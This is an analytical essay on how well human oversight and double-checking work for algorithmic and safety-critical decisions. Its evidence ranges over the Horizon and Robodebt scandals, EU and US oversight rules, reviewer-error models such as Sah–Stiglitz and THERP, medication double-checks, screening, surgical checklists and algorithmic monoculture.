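Green describes something similar in Detroit, where police arrested the wrong man because of a false facial recognition match. The companies that supplied the system and the police chief all blamed the investigators, and the chief said that facial recognition had not failed. Yet he had also admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time, so investigators would have had to reject nearly every match.

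The operator sometimes deserves part of the blame. In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona, while its safety driver was watching a television show on her phone. The Parliament Magazine reports that the car alerted her only 0.2 seconds before the collision. American investigators thought an attentive driver could probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe, but they also faulted Uber for doing too little to keep her attentive. The driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment, but prosecutors found no basis for charging Uber, so the criminal case could not address the company's part in the crash.

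### Evidence before use

Green would make an agency justify both the algorithm and the oversight before using either. He would ban some uses, such as police facial recognition. For other uses, the choice would depend on how much individual discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is.

| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| **Trustworthy algorithm** | Mainly or only the algorithm decides | People decide, with the algorithm's help if research shows a benefit |
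| **Untrustworthy algorithm** | People decide, with the algorithm's help if research shows a benefit | Only people decide |

Green would assume that human oversight does not work until an agency proves otherwise. To prove it, the agency has to test people and the algorithm together. Green suggests starting with laboratory experiments on lay people, which are quick and cheap, and then testing the staff who would do the job. The public or an elected body would have to approve the plan before the agency introduced the system, much as the city council in Cambridge, Massachusetts, must approve surveillance technology. The agency would continue to monitor the results afterward.

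He does not defend human decisions in general, and warns that too much human involvement could worsen the results when a reliable algorithm makes a routine decision. Elsewhere, though, he would have people decide alone by default, and he does not ask an agency to prove that its existing staff decide well. Where a formula would outperform them, as in many of the comparisons with clinicians, people go on making worse decisions during the years spent on tests and approval.

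### What the rules demand

According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively, which takes more than including a person in the process. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system safely. Providers must also enable them to "remain aware" of automation bias.

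An extra rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watchlist, bars anyone from acting on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. But EU or national lawmakers can exempt policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider the rule disproportionate. Such an exemption could cover the kind of police work that led to the wrongful arrest in Detroit.

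People can know about automation bias and still defer to the system, and Green cites research in which the bias persisted after training. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) adds that regulators still lack clear standards for when oversight is effective or when an overseer understands a system well enough. A provider can prove that a stop button works much more easily than it can prove that people will press it when they should.

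These duties do not apply yet. According to the National Law Review, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for systems used in areas such as employment, credit and law enforcement. For AI in products already covered by their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices and machinery, the duties apply from 2 August 2028, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a guide from AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator.

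The American rule for weapons is less specific about what a person must do. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't require a person to approve every strike. According to Breaking Defense (2023), an official said when the Pentagon released the directive that it prohibited no particular weapon system. The flexible wording is useful because a gun that defends a ship against missiles may have only seconds to fire. But a commander who switches such a gun on and an operator who approves each shot could both claim to have exercised appropriate judgement.

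The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* explains that the directive classifies autonomous weapons mainly by the operator's role in selecting and engaging targets. This classification does not establish what the operator can actually do in that role. The Department of Defense also requires a weapon to have performed well under realistic conditions, which is closer to the evidence Green wants, but a weapon's reliability does not prove that the person supervising it would notice a failure.

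The directive may soon change. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update within 90 days. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* described the update as pending in late July. The deadline passed in early September, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that a Senate committee has endorsed a draft law that would put the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" into statute.

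### Assumptions about the reviewer

The EDPS lists twelve mistaken assumptions that organisations make about human oversight. For example, designers may expect a system to hand unusual cases over to a person, but software that cannot detect that a case is unusual won't do so.

Human review can also fail because reviewers have little practical power to change decisions. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three groups that received different levels of support. Advisers had the authority to change a person's group, but they had heavy workloads, too little training and no clear guidance on when to use it. Some managers discouraged or forbade changes because they feared scrutiny from their superiors.

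Even a reviewer with enough time and authority may have other priorities. The EU's Joint Research Centre ran experiments with 1,400 professionals on hiring and lending decisions. Some saw recommendations from an algorithm designed to reduce bias, and others from one that wasn't. The participants were no more inclined to follow the fairer algorithm, and they tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness.

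The EDPS also warns that an organisation may test a system less thoroughly because it expects reviewers to catch the errors. Its example is IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended unsafe cancer treatments in some cases. Its makers had relied on doctors to notice these errors, but many doctors lacked the time or understanding to challenge the system. If reviewers catch 40% of failures but relaxed testing doubles the number of failures, 20% more failures get through than with careful testing and no review.

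### Horizon

In 1999 the British Post Office began installing an accounting system called Horizon. Bugs in the system sometimes made branches appear short of money. The Post Office demanded the missing money from the sub-postmasters who ran the branches, and accused many of them of theft or false accounting. By 2015 courts had convicted more than 900 people in cases that involved Horizon evidence. The Post Office itself had prosecuted about 700 of them.

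Many people were in a position to stop this. Auditors visited branches, counted the cash and compared it with Horizon's figure. They could count correctly and still report a false shortfall, because the software was faulty. Prosecutors, juries and judges relied on the same records. English courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless somebody produced evidence otherwise, and the Post Office and Fujitsu held most of that evidence.

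Sub-postmasters noticed Horizon's errors, though, and reported unexplained shortfalls for years. Many later testified that the helpline had told them nobody else had the problem. They could not correct the system, and the organisations that could correct it treated their complaints as excuses. In 2013 independent accountants hired by the Post Office confirmed defects that had affected dozens of branches. The Post Office kept defending Horizon until 2019, when a High Court judge who had examined the technical evidence ruled that bugs had caused shortfalls. Parliament quashed most of the remaining convictions in 2024.

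By then, people had gone to prison or lost their homes. The public inquiry found a real possibility that 13 people had killed themselves because of false shortfalls. The harm was catastrophic for those families, though not for the country as a whole.

Horizon supports Green's claim that layers of human review can fail together, and the sub-postmasters fit Elish's description of a moral crumple zone. It gives less support to his claim that an oversight requirement legitimises a bad system, because the Post Office did not need such a requirement to adopt Horizon. People also eventually exposed the fault, once they had evidence from outside the branch accounts.

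### Robodebt

Australia's welfare agency, Centrelink, had long compared the income claimants declared with the income employers reported to the tax office. When the figures differed, staff could ask employers for payroll records before deciding whether a claimant owed money. From 2016 an automated scheme, later known as Robodebt, replaced most of this work. Unless claimants supplied better information, the scheme spread their annual income evenly over 26 fortnights, even though benefits depended on what they earned in each fortnight.

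Suppose somebody earned A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost their job and claimed benefits for the other 13 fortnights. Averaging assigns them A$500 in every fortnight, including those in which they earned nothing. If benefits fall by 50 cents for each dollar of fortnightly income above A$100, the formula calculates an overpayment of A$200 for each fortnight on benefits, and the claimant receives a demand for A$2,600 that they don't owe.

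Centrelink had investigated about 20,000 discrepancies a year before the automated scheme, which at one point sent out about 20,000 letters a week. If each letter took two hours to check properly, checking them all would have required around 1,000 full-time staff. According to the Federal Court judgment that approved a settlement in 2021, the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people.

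According to the EDPS, employees in the Robodebt scheme were formally responsible for checking the notices, but many processed them without a proper review, partly because managers set targets for volume. People often say instead that Robodebt removed human review. Both accounts could be right if the government removed the investigation but still had staff process the notices. Robodebt would then show that harm can follow when real review is absent and, as Green would predict, that nominal review does little to prevent it.

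Careful review of every notice would still have been an expensive way to deal with one wrong formula. Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging did not fit the law. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that hears welfare appeals, ruled in several cases that an averaged income could not prove a debt. The government did not appeal his rulings and kept averaging other people's incomes until late 2019. His review helped the claimants in those cases, but nobody with the power to stop the scheme acted on his rulings.

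### Whether better design would help

Defenders of human oversight can answer that these reviewers failed because their organisations gave them bad information or bad incentives, and that this can be fixed. Gaube and colleagues developed their framework at a 2025 seminar at Dagstuhl, a German computer science centre. It sets out five conditions for successful oversight, three for monitoring and two for intervention.

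- The right information has to be available to the overseer in time.
- The overseer has to notice it.
- The overseer has to interpret it correctly.
- The overseer has to be capable of acting, which takes authority, skill and willingness.
- An effective intervention has to be feasible in the circumstances.

Horizon failed mainly on the first condition, because the courts lacked the records of known bugs. Staff who processed Robodebt notices had a better chance of seeing that annual income was poor evidence of fortnightly earnings, but their targets discouraged them from acting on that problem. Better training would not have fixed either failure.

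Improving only some of the five conditions can also help less than expected. If each condition held in 90% of cases, independently of the others, all five would hold in only about 59%. Raising one of them to 99% would increase that figure to about 65%.

Gaube and colleagues turned the framework into a template and tried it on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, the template exposed a risk that two overseers would each leave the responsibility to the other. Finding such risks is useful for planning, but the exercise did not measure whether the template reduces harm. The framework also allows for part of Green's case. It describes people as poorly suited to long periods of passive monitoring, and real-time oversight as possibly infeasible where several AI systems interact.

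### Testing the reviewer

Green and his critics can agree on testing whether a particular arrangement works before anyone relies on it. An opinion piece in The Parliament Magazine, written while the AI Act was still a proposal, argued that the law should require randomised controlled trials of human oversight before a high-risk system is approved. It argued that nobody should use a system in that form if a trial showed that reviewers could not prevent its biases.

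A trial could randomly assign cases with known answers to the system alone, a person alone, or both together. Counting both kinds of error would show whether the reviewer removes more harm than they add. The Joint Research Centre's experiments show that trials with working professionals are practical.

Reviewers' ability to catch rare errors is harder to test. If a system errs once in 1,000 cases, reviewers have to check about 10,000 cases to encounter ten errors. If they caught seven of the ten, the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 35% to 93%. Airport security avoids this problem by using software that inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real luggage and records whether the screener notices. The EDPS recommends this method for other kinds of oversight. An organisation that planted 200 errors and found that reviewers caught 140 would know that the catch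 rate for errors of that kind was roughly 63% to 76%.

Planted errors only measure how well people catch mistakes that somebody has thought of. Before sending any letters, Centrelink could have tested whether staff working to a target would reject false debts, using a few hundred old cases with known payslips. A warning centre can run a similar test with simulated missile attacks, though a drill is calmer than a real crisis.

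## How much a second check reduces error

Planted errors can show how often one reviewer lets a bad action through. Two reviewers who each miss one bad action in ten can together miss more than one in a hundred, because people often miss the same errors. A second reviewer also blocks some good actions. Watson and Sides, in *Check Mate*, observe that high-hazard industries commonly rely on two-person checks and trust them despite a lack of supporting evidence.

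### What two approvals cost

*Human Fallibility and Economic Organization* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1985) models how organisations combine their members' errors. The model was designed for investment projects but fits any decision to approve or reject. A reviewer approves a good action with probability p1 and a bad one with a lower probability, p2. Reviewers tell each other only whether they approve, and their errors are independent.

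Sah and Stiglitz compare two ways of organising two reviewers. In a *hierarchy*, an action goes ahead only if both approve it. In a *polyarchy*, one approval is enough.

| | Good actions approved | Bad actions approved |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | p1 | p2 |
| Both must approve | p1² | p2² |
| Either can approve | p1(2 − p1) | p2(2 − p2) |

The last row adds the probabilities of two cases. Either the first reviewer approves, with probability p, or the first rejects and the second approves, with probability (1 − p)p. The total is p + (1 − p)p, or p(2 − p).

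When the reviewers agree, both rules give the same result. The rules differ only when one reviewer approves and the other rejects, which has probability 2p(1 − p). It therefore pays to require both approvals if the actions that split the reviewers do more harm than good on average. The factor of 2 cancels out, which leaves this condition:

**share bad × loss × p2(1 − p2) > share good × gain × p1(1 − p1)**

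The same condition determines whether requiring two approvals is better than using a single reviewer, because the second reviewer changes the outcome only by rejecting something the first approved. If good and bad actions have equal total stakes, requiring both approvals is better when reviewers wrongly accept more often than they wrongly reject.

Catastrophic errors are usually rare, which changes the calculation. Suppose a system proposes a million actions, of which 1 in 1,000 is bad, and each reviewer approves 95% of good actions and 10% of bad ones. The last column below gives the break-even point for the most recently added reviewer, as the harm from a bad action divided by the gain from a good one.

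| Reviewers who must all approve | Bad actions approved | Good actions blocked | Break-even ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 0% | |
| One | 100 | 5% | About 56 |
| Two | 10 | 9.75% | About 527 |
| Three | 1 | About 14.3% | About 5,000 |

The second reviewer stops 90 more bad actions but also blocks about 47,450 more good ones, so adding the reviewer is worthwhile only if the harm from a bad action is more than about 527 times the benefit of a good one. Each further reviewer stops a tenth as many bad actions as the one before and blocks nearly as many good ones, so the ratio of harm to benefit needed to justify each addition is more than nine times that for the previous one.

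These figures leave out the cost of the reviewers' time. The second reviewer has to check about 949,000 actions to find the 90 bad ones. If each check costs as much as a good action gains, the break-even ratio rises from 527 to about 11,000. The ratio falls if blocked actions are only delayed. Without counting reviewers' time, it would be about 53 for an organisation that can recover nine tenths of the value of wrongly blocked actions.

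The condition also uses averages, so a firm that could not survive a single bad action has a reason to add the second reviewer even below the threshold. In missile warning, the difficult term in the formula is the harm from wrongly blocking a warning, which could leave a real attack unanswered.

Adding a third person can do better than either two-person rule. If two approvals out of three are enough, the reviewers in the example let through 28 bad actions and block about 0.7% of good ones, while a single reviewer lets through 100 and blocks 5%. Sah and Stiglitz show that an organisation can combine hierarchies and polyarchies, with enough layers, to make almost no errors, however fallible its members are, as long as they judge better than chance. They conclude that cost is what prevents perfect decision making.

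That conclusion depends on more than money. Sah and Stiglitz acknowledge that extra layers take time and that people make mistakes in passing on information. A warning centre with a few minutes to assess an alarm can't add many layers. The conclusion also depends on reviewers making their errors independently, because no number of reviewers can catch an error that all of them are bound to make.

### Putting a number on dependence

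Engineers who study nuclear plants have had to estimate how often one operator's error leads to another. Their best-known method is the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction, or THERP, which Swain and Guttmann (1980) described in *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*. An analyst breaks a job into steps, gives each step a human error probability, and combines the steps in a branching diagram to find the chance that the whole job fails.

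A companion guide by Bell and Swain (1983), *A Procedure for Conducting a Human Reliability Analysis for Nuclear Power Plants*, works through an example with these values:

- An operator skips a given step in a long written procedure without tick boxes 1 time in 100.
- An operator misreads an analogue meter 3 times in 1,000, and a digital one 1 time in 1,000.
- An operator picks the wrong switch from a group of similar ones 3 times in 1,000.

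Each value has a range, typically from a third of the estimate to three times it. The values apply to experienced staff not under unusual stress. Bell and Swain say that most of them are extrapolated from similar tasks outside nuclear plants, and that the ranges are based on judgement rather than statistics. An analyst who used the values unchanged for an officer facing a missile alarm would probably underestimate the risk of error.

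THERP then increases the probability of the second error when the first has happened. In the formulas below, N is the probability that the second person fails if the two errors are independent. The last two columns continue the earlier example, in which N is 0.10 and the first reviewer has let through 100 bad actions.

| Dependence | Chance that the second check also fails | With N = 0.10 | Bad actions that pass both |
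|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | N | 10% | 10 |
| Low | (1 + 19N)/20 | 14.5% | About 15 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6N)/7 | 22.9% | About 23 |
| High | (1 + N)/2 | 55% | 55 |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 100 |

In all five formulas, the second reviewer is certain to miss some share of the first reviewer's errors and is as likely to catch each of the others as an independent reviewer would be. That share is 5% at low dependence, about 14% at moderate dependence and 50% at high dependence.

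Dependence between the reviewers sets a minimum on the number of errors that get through. Suppose the organisation replaces its second reviewer with one who misses only 1 bad action in 1,000. If the reviewers are independent, the number of bad actions that pass both falls from 10 to 0.1. With low dependence, it falls only from about 15 to 5. Beyond a certain point, the organisation gains more by giving the second reviewer different evidence than by finding a better reviewer.

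Reviewers who think alike also disagree less about good actions. If dependence is equally strong for good and bad actions, the second reviewer stops proportionally fewer of both, and the break-even ratio of 527 doesn't change. But each review still takes as much time as before. If that time is worth as much as a good action gains, the ratio with high dependence would be about 21,600 instead of 11,000.

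### Where the formulas come from

The THERP formulas are less precise than they look. Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, point out that the shares of 5%, 14% and 50% had no documented technical basis. The handbook recommended revising them once data became available, but analysts have used them unchanged for more than forty years.

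Yang and Park tried to estimate the shares from an experiment in which students used a simplified nuclear plant simulator to raise a reactor's power from 2% to 50%. They chose students because professionals rarely made errors on the simulator. For pairs of actions in the procedure, they counted how many of the students who failed at the earlier action also failed at the later one. In one pair, 2 of 15 students got the earlier action wrong and both also got the later one wrong, a dependence of 100%.

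Their paper lists eight pairs as examples, with dependence ranging from about 20% to 100%. All eight are above THERP's moderate level, and five are at about the high level or above. These figures are weak evidence of how high dependence is in general, because the calculation could hardly have produced a low one for these pairs. Each pair included at least one student who failed at both actions. If five students failed at the earlier action and only one of them also failed at the later one, the estimate was already about 20%.

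The experiment has other limits as evidence about a second reviewer. Each student performed both actions, so the estimates describe how one person's errors follow one another. Yang and Park also used a figure from another method to assume that students would fail 1 time in 1,000 if their errors were independent. If some of the actions were simply hard for students, the calculation would count the extra failures as dependence.

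They then looked for features that predict dependence. Dependence was about 26 percentage points lower when the two actions used different areas of the display, other things being equal. It was about 28 points higher when the actions required different kinds of thinking, perhaps because operators often diagnose a problem and then act on the diagnosis. The six features they tested explained only about 37% of the variation, and they call the analysis preliminary.

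The THERP formulas can also conflict with the laws of probability, as Herberger and Boring show in *Human Failure Event Dependence* (2016). If one event happens 70% of the time and another 4%, the second can occur in at most 5.7% of the cases where the first does, but the formula for complete dependence sets the figure at 100%. The conflict disappears when both events are equally likely, as they are for two reviewers with the same error rate, or when N means the error rate without any influence from the earlier error, as Yang and Park define it.

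Herberger and Boring's other criticism, which matters more for human checks, is that THERP has no formula for an error that makes the next one less likely, such as when an operator who has failed to start one pump takes more care with the next. Similarly, a reviewer who knows that a colleague is careless may check that colleague's work more carefully.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has developed a newer method for identifying why two errors might be connected. As Kichline, Xing and Chang (2022) explain in *Dependency Analysis Using the Integrated Human Event Analysis System Human Reliability Analysis*, the analyst checks whether the two tasks share equipment, time, people, a location or a procedure. The analyst assumes complete dependence if a faulty procedure probably caused the first error, the second task uses the same procedure, and nobody has a chance to correct it in between.

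In other cases the analyst raises the second error's probability. If the first error leaves people with a wrong picture of the situation, the method's initial estimate adds a 30% chance of failure, which would raise a basic rate of 10% to 37%. The analyst can omit this addition if another crew or a different source of information could correct the picture. In June 1980, for example, sensor data showed officers that the missile counts they saw were false.

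### Two nurses, one dose

Medicine offers the best field evidence on deliberate checking, because hospitals have required it for decades and researchers can observe it directly. In *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (Westbrook, Li and colleagues, 2020), observers watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses to 1,523 patients on nine wards of an Australian children's hospital. A reviewer who did not know which doses had been double-checked then compared the observers' notes with the patients' records to find errors.

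Hospital policy required a double-check for 3,563 of the doses. Nurses checked only 36 of these (1%) independently, meaning the second nurse verified the details without hints from the first. For 92.5%, the check was "primed", meaning one nurse gave the other information that could influence the result, such as by announcing the dose before the colleague had worked it out. The other 6.5% had an incomplete check or none.

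Where policy required a double-check, the odds of an error were 11% lower when it was done than when it wasn't, but the plausible range ran from 35% lower to 21% higher. So the study found no clear benefit, though it could not rule out a moderate one. It included too few independent checks to show much about their effect.

The result was different for the 1,577 doses where policy left the choice to the nurse. Nurses double-checked 416 of them, and the odds of an error were 29% lower when they did (plausible range 5% to 46%). People who choose to check may pay more attention than people who have to, or the nurses who asked for a check may have been more careful in general. The study can't separate these explanations.

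Each double-check took 6.4 minutes on average, or 107 hours for every 1,000 doses. On a busy ward, that time comes from other patients.

Koyama, Maddox and colleagues (2019), in *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, found 13 studies of double-checking and rated only three as good. One, which observed 1,058 doses in a Finnish hospital, found that double-checking was associated with 56% lower odds of an error. In another, a simulation, researchers planted two errors for pairs of nurses to find.

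| Planted error | Found with a single check | Found with a double-check |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong dose | 9% | 33% |
| Wrong drug | 54% | 100% |

These are large differences, but the trial had only 43 pairs of nurses, and the plausible range for the effect on the dose error included no benefit. The two groups also handled different drugs, and the double-check group gave insulin, which nurses may treat with extra care under any policy. Nurses who double-checked still missed two thirds of the wrong doses.

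An older trial on Australian wards for elderly patients covered about 129,000 doses. It recorded 2.1 errors per 1,000 doses with two nurses and 3.0 with one. That reduction of nearly 30% is much less than independent checks by two competent nurses should achieve. The trial probably missed many errors, though, because it relied partly on voluntary reports.

The Institute for Safe Medication Practices, an American non-profit organisation, objected to the review's conclusion that there was too little evidence of a benefit. In *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn't Dissuade Providers From Using Them*, it agreed that good studies are scarce but defended independent checks for selected uses. The evidence is compatible with that position, because studies of primed checks can't show that independent checks fail. Those studies do show that a rule requiring two nurses mostly produces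 primed checks.

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking*, reviewed 14 studies of whether nurses follow double-checking rules. Common obstacles were interruptions, heavy workloads, crowded medicine rooms and having no colleague free. Some nurses also thought the check unnecessary. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a hospital simulation with opioids, staff carried out a median of only one of the seven items in the double-check.

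Zhao and colleagues report that reminders, training with feedback and barcode systems that record each check have all improved compliance in some studies. But a record usually shows only that a second nurse signed, so a hospital could reach 100% compliance even if none of the checks were independent.

### Reading scans and pausing before surgery

Breast-screening programmes in Britain and many other European countries have two people read each mammogram. A reader's most serious mistake is to clear a woman who has cancer, but readers can also mistakenly recall healthy women for more tests. A programme can recall every woman whom either reader flags, which catches more cancers but also causes more false alarms. It can instead have a third reader or a discussion settle disagreements, which is known as arbitration.

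In 2008, Paul Taylor and Henry Potts pooled the available studies comparing double reading with single reading. Double reading with arbitration increased the number of cancers found by roughly 8% (plausible range 2% to 15%). It also reduced recalls by about 6%, although this effect varied widely between studies. These results fit Sah and Stiglitz's model, which predicts that both kinds of error will fall when a third person settles disagreements.

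The gain is still smaller than it would be if the readers' errors were independent. If a single reader misses 20 of every 100 cancers, an independent second reader would miss only 4 of those 20, so the two together could find 96 instead of 80, an increase of 20%. An increase of 8% would leave about 14 undetected. Arbitrators may account for part of the difference by wrongly dismissing cancers that one reader found. The rest probably comes from tumours that are hard for anyone to see.

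Sian Taylor-Phillips and colleagues tested one way of making readers more independent, in a trial at 46 English screening centres that covered about 1.2 million women. If readers tire as they work through a batch, two people who read it in the same order will both be tired when they reach the same scans. The researchers randomly assigned each batch to be read by the second reader in either the same order as the first or the reverse. Readers found cancer in 0.88% of women with the reversed order and 0.87% with the same order, a difference well within chance. Detection did not fall as a batch went on, so there was no shared decline for the reversed order to offset. An organisation needs to know why its reviewers make the same errors before it can make their errors more independent.

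Surgical checklists differ from other checks because the whole team confirms basic facts aloud, such as the patient's identity, the operation and any allergies. The World Health Organization's checklist has 19 items, split across three pauses: before anaesthesia, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the room. Atul Gawande's group, with Alex Haynes as lead author, published the first large study in 2009. David Urbach's team published a study of 101 Ontario hospitals in 2014, and Arvid Haugen's team published a trial at two Norwegian hospitals in 2015.

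| | Haynes | Urbach | Haugen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Before and after, in eight hospitals worldwide | Before and after, across Ontario | Departments started in random order |
| Operations | About 7,700 | About 216,000 | About 4,500 |
| Complications | 11.0% to 7.0% | 3.86% to 3.82% | 19.9% to 11.5% |
| Deaths | 1.5% to 0.8% | 0.71% to 0.65% | 1.6% to 1.0% |

The Norwegian study has the strongest design of the three, because other improvements during the study would also have affected the departments that had not yet started. Its results support a real reduction in complications, though the fall in deaths could have been due to chance. In Ontario, the changes in both complications and deaths were small enough to be due to chance.

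One explanation for the disagreement is that the Ontario hospitals adopted the checklist because the government required it, often without the training and local adjustment that came with the studies. They reported almost perfect compliance, but nobody observed how the teams used the checklist. The Australian wards had the same gap between recorded and actual checks. Another explanation is that Ontario's complication rate was already low, or that its hospital records missed many complications, leaving less improvement to detect.

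### When an extra safeguard makes things worse

A second check can waste time and block good actions. Scott Sagan, whose history of the American nuclear forces described safeguards that created new dangers, argues that an extra safeguard can also increase the risk it is meant to reduce. He made the case in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), after experts had called for more guards at nuclear facilities in response to the attacks of 11 September 2001. He identifies three ways that adding guards could make a facility less secure.

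An added check can increase risk through common-mode error, in which the added part causes the others to fail. A guard has keys, weapons and knowledge of the defences, so a guard who secretly works for terrorists is more dangerous than an outsider. If each guard has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being such an insider, a force of 20 has about a 2% chance of including at least one, and a force of 40 nearly 4%. The extra guards may still be worthwhile if they stop enough outside attacks, but beyond some number the added insider risk will exceed the added protection.

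Sagan's next mechanism is shirking. People may check less carefully when they know somebody else is also checking. Two reviewers who each miss 32% of bad actions let through about as many as one reviewer who misses 10%, even if their errors are independent. *Redundant Automation Monitoring* reports an experiment in which people who shared the monitoring of automated equipment put in less effort, but not when they expected feedback on their own performance.

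The last is overcompensation, in which people feel safer and take bigger risks. Operators might run a plant closer to its limits because it has an added backup. Output then rises, and the chance of an accident may be the same as before the backup was added, or higher.

Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated adding guards to a simple security system to see how these effects combine. The results supported two of Sagan's three hypotheses. Common-mode error could make the system less secure as it grew, and shirking wasted effort and made that effect worse. Overcompensation did not make the system backfire. The simulation only works out the consequences of its assumptions, so it doesn't show that real plants have too many guards.

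Matthew Bunn, a nuclear security specialist at Harvard, adds in his reply, *Thinking about how many guards will do the job*, that a larger guard force may weaken each guard's sense of being a valued member of a team. He reports some evidence of such problems at American plants after 2001. But he points out, as Sagan acknowledges, that these arguments show only that the size of a guard force needs careful thought, not that more guards would bring no substantial benefit.

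Whether Sagan's argument applies to a second reviewer depends largely on that reviewer's powers. If the second reviewer can only veto, and the first works as carefully as before, the pair can never approve more bad actions than the first would have approved alone. Even if the second reviewer's judgement depends completely on the first's, the second review is merely useless. The danger of adding a veto-only reviewer comes from shirking and overcompensation. An organisation can reduce shirking by measuring each reviewer's performance separately, and overcompensation by refusing to relax its other precautions.

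Adding a person or device that can start an action is more dangerous than adding one that can only veto it, because each addition is another way for harm to begin. The miswired sabotage alarm at Volk Field was an extra safeguard of this kind. A veto can also be dangerous when it blocks an action that would prevent a disaster, such as the emergency cooling at Three Mile Island.

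## Whether automated systems fail together

If a thousand hospitals use the same program, a dangerous prescription that gets past it in one hospital gets past it in all of them. A thousand pharmacists who err just as often but independently would let the prescription through in only some of the hospitals.

The average number of errors is the same either way, as it was for the lender with a shared fault, so the argument for people depends on two claims. The first is that automated systems tend to make the same mistakes as one another. The second is that people don't, so their mistakes partly cancel out. The evidence for the first claim is much better.

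### The same average with wider swings

Raaj Sah, who built the model of approvals with Joseph Stiglitz, also studied societies in which a few fallible people hold most of the authority. In *Fallibility in Human Organizations and Political Systems* (1991), he compares distributing authority to dividing a fortune among investment managers who act independently. If the managers are chosen at random from the same pool, giving all the money to one of them leaves the average result unchanged but makes very good and very bad results more likely.

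If each manager's annual return is normally distributed, with a mean of 5% and a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, a single manager would lose more than 30% in about one year in 25. If the money is split equally among a hundred managers whose returns are independent, the standard deviation of their combined return falls to 2 points, and a loss of 30% practically never happens.

Wider swings do lasting damage if there is a threshold below which recovery is hard. Sah gives the example of a country whose credit rating collapses, which makes borrowing expensive for years and stops projects that would have helped it recover. One bad ruler can push a country below such a threshold, and a good successor then starts from a much worse position.

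Sah recognises that concentration also has advantages. A central authority can coordinate, and a society that depends on a few people has reason to choose them carefully. Similarly, a company can test one program far more thoroughly than anyone can test a thousand pharmacists, so the shared program may also perform better on average. Sah replies that methods for selecting people lag behind changing needs, and that a larger group is more likely to include somebody suited to unforeseen conditions.

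The calculation also assumes that the managers act independently. If their returns had a correlation of 0.4, the standard deviation with a hundred managers would be about 13 points instead of 2, and a loss of 30% would happen about once in 330 years. That is still much less often than once in 25 years, but most of the reduction in standard deviation would be lost.

### When a better algorithm lowers the average

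In Sah's argument, the average quality of decisions stays the same. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, show that a shared algorithm can also lower that average, even if it is more accurate than the people it replaces and no unusual event occurs.

In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool of candidates. Each firm ranks the candidates using either its own human evaluator or an algorithm that gives both firms the same ranking. The firms then hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available.

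A small example shows the problem. Three candidates are worth $200,000, $100,000 and nothing to a firm. Rankings follow the Mallows model, one of those that Kleinberg and Raghavan consider, in which a ranking becomes less likely with each swap of neighbours that separates it from the true order. If each swap makes a ranking 50% as likely for a human evaluator and 46% as likely for the algorithm, the human puts the best candidate first 57% of the time and the algorithm 60%. The firms' average hires are then worth:

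| | Firm A | Firm B |
|---|---|---|
| Both use human evaluators | $124,100 | $124,100 |
| Only firm A uses the algorithm | $127,700 | $122,900 |
| Both use the algorithm | $123,600 | $123,600 |

Each firm gains by switching to the algorithm, whatever the other firm does. But when both switch, both end up slightly worse off than if neither had. The firm that hires second gets the algorithm's second choice, whereas a separate evaluator would have judged the remaining candidates afresh. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to Braess's paradox, in which a new road can make everyone's journey slower.

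Their theorem proves that such a case exists under two fairly natural conditions, but not that such cases are common or cause large losses. Here the loss is about 0.5%, and it disappears if the algorithm puts the best candidate first 61% of the time. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) puts a limit on the loss in a related hiring market and concludes that monoculture there does not seem to endanger overall welfare. For catastrophic risk, the more serious worry is still a shock in which every user of a system meets, at the same time, a case the system handles badly.

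### Counting independent judges

A simple formula converts shared errors into a loss of independent opinions:

**effective number = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)**

N is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. When ρ is 0, one judge's errors don't help predict another's, and when ρ is 1, the judges always err together. The formula comes from the variance of an average. If each judge's error has variance σ², the average error of N judges has variance σ²/N if they are independent and σ²(1 + (N − 1)ρ)/N if they are correlated. The effective number is how many independent judges would give an equally reliable average.

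Ten copies of a model with an error correlation of 0.68 are equivalent to 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.68), or about 1.4, independent judges. Adding more copies hardly helps, because the effective number cannot exceed 1 divided by the correlation, which is about 1.5 here.

| Judges | Error correlation | Ten count as | Most that any number can count as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human forecasters, low estimate | 0.10 | 5.3 | 10 |
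| Human forecasters, high estimate | 0.30 | 2.7 | 3.3 |
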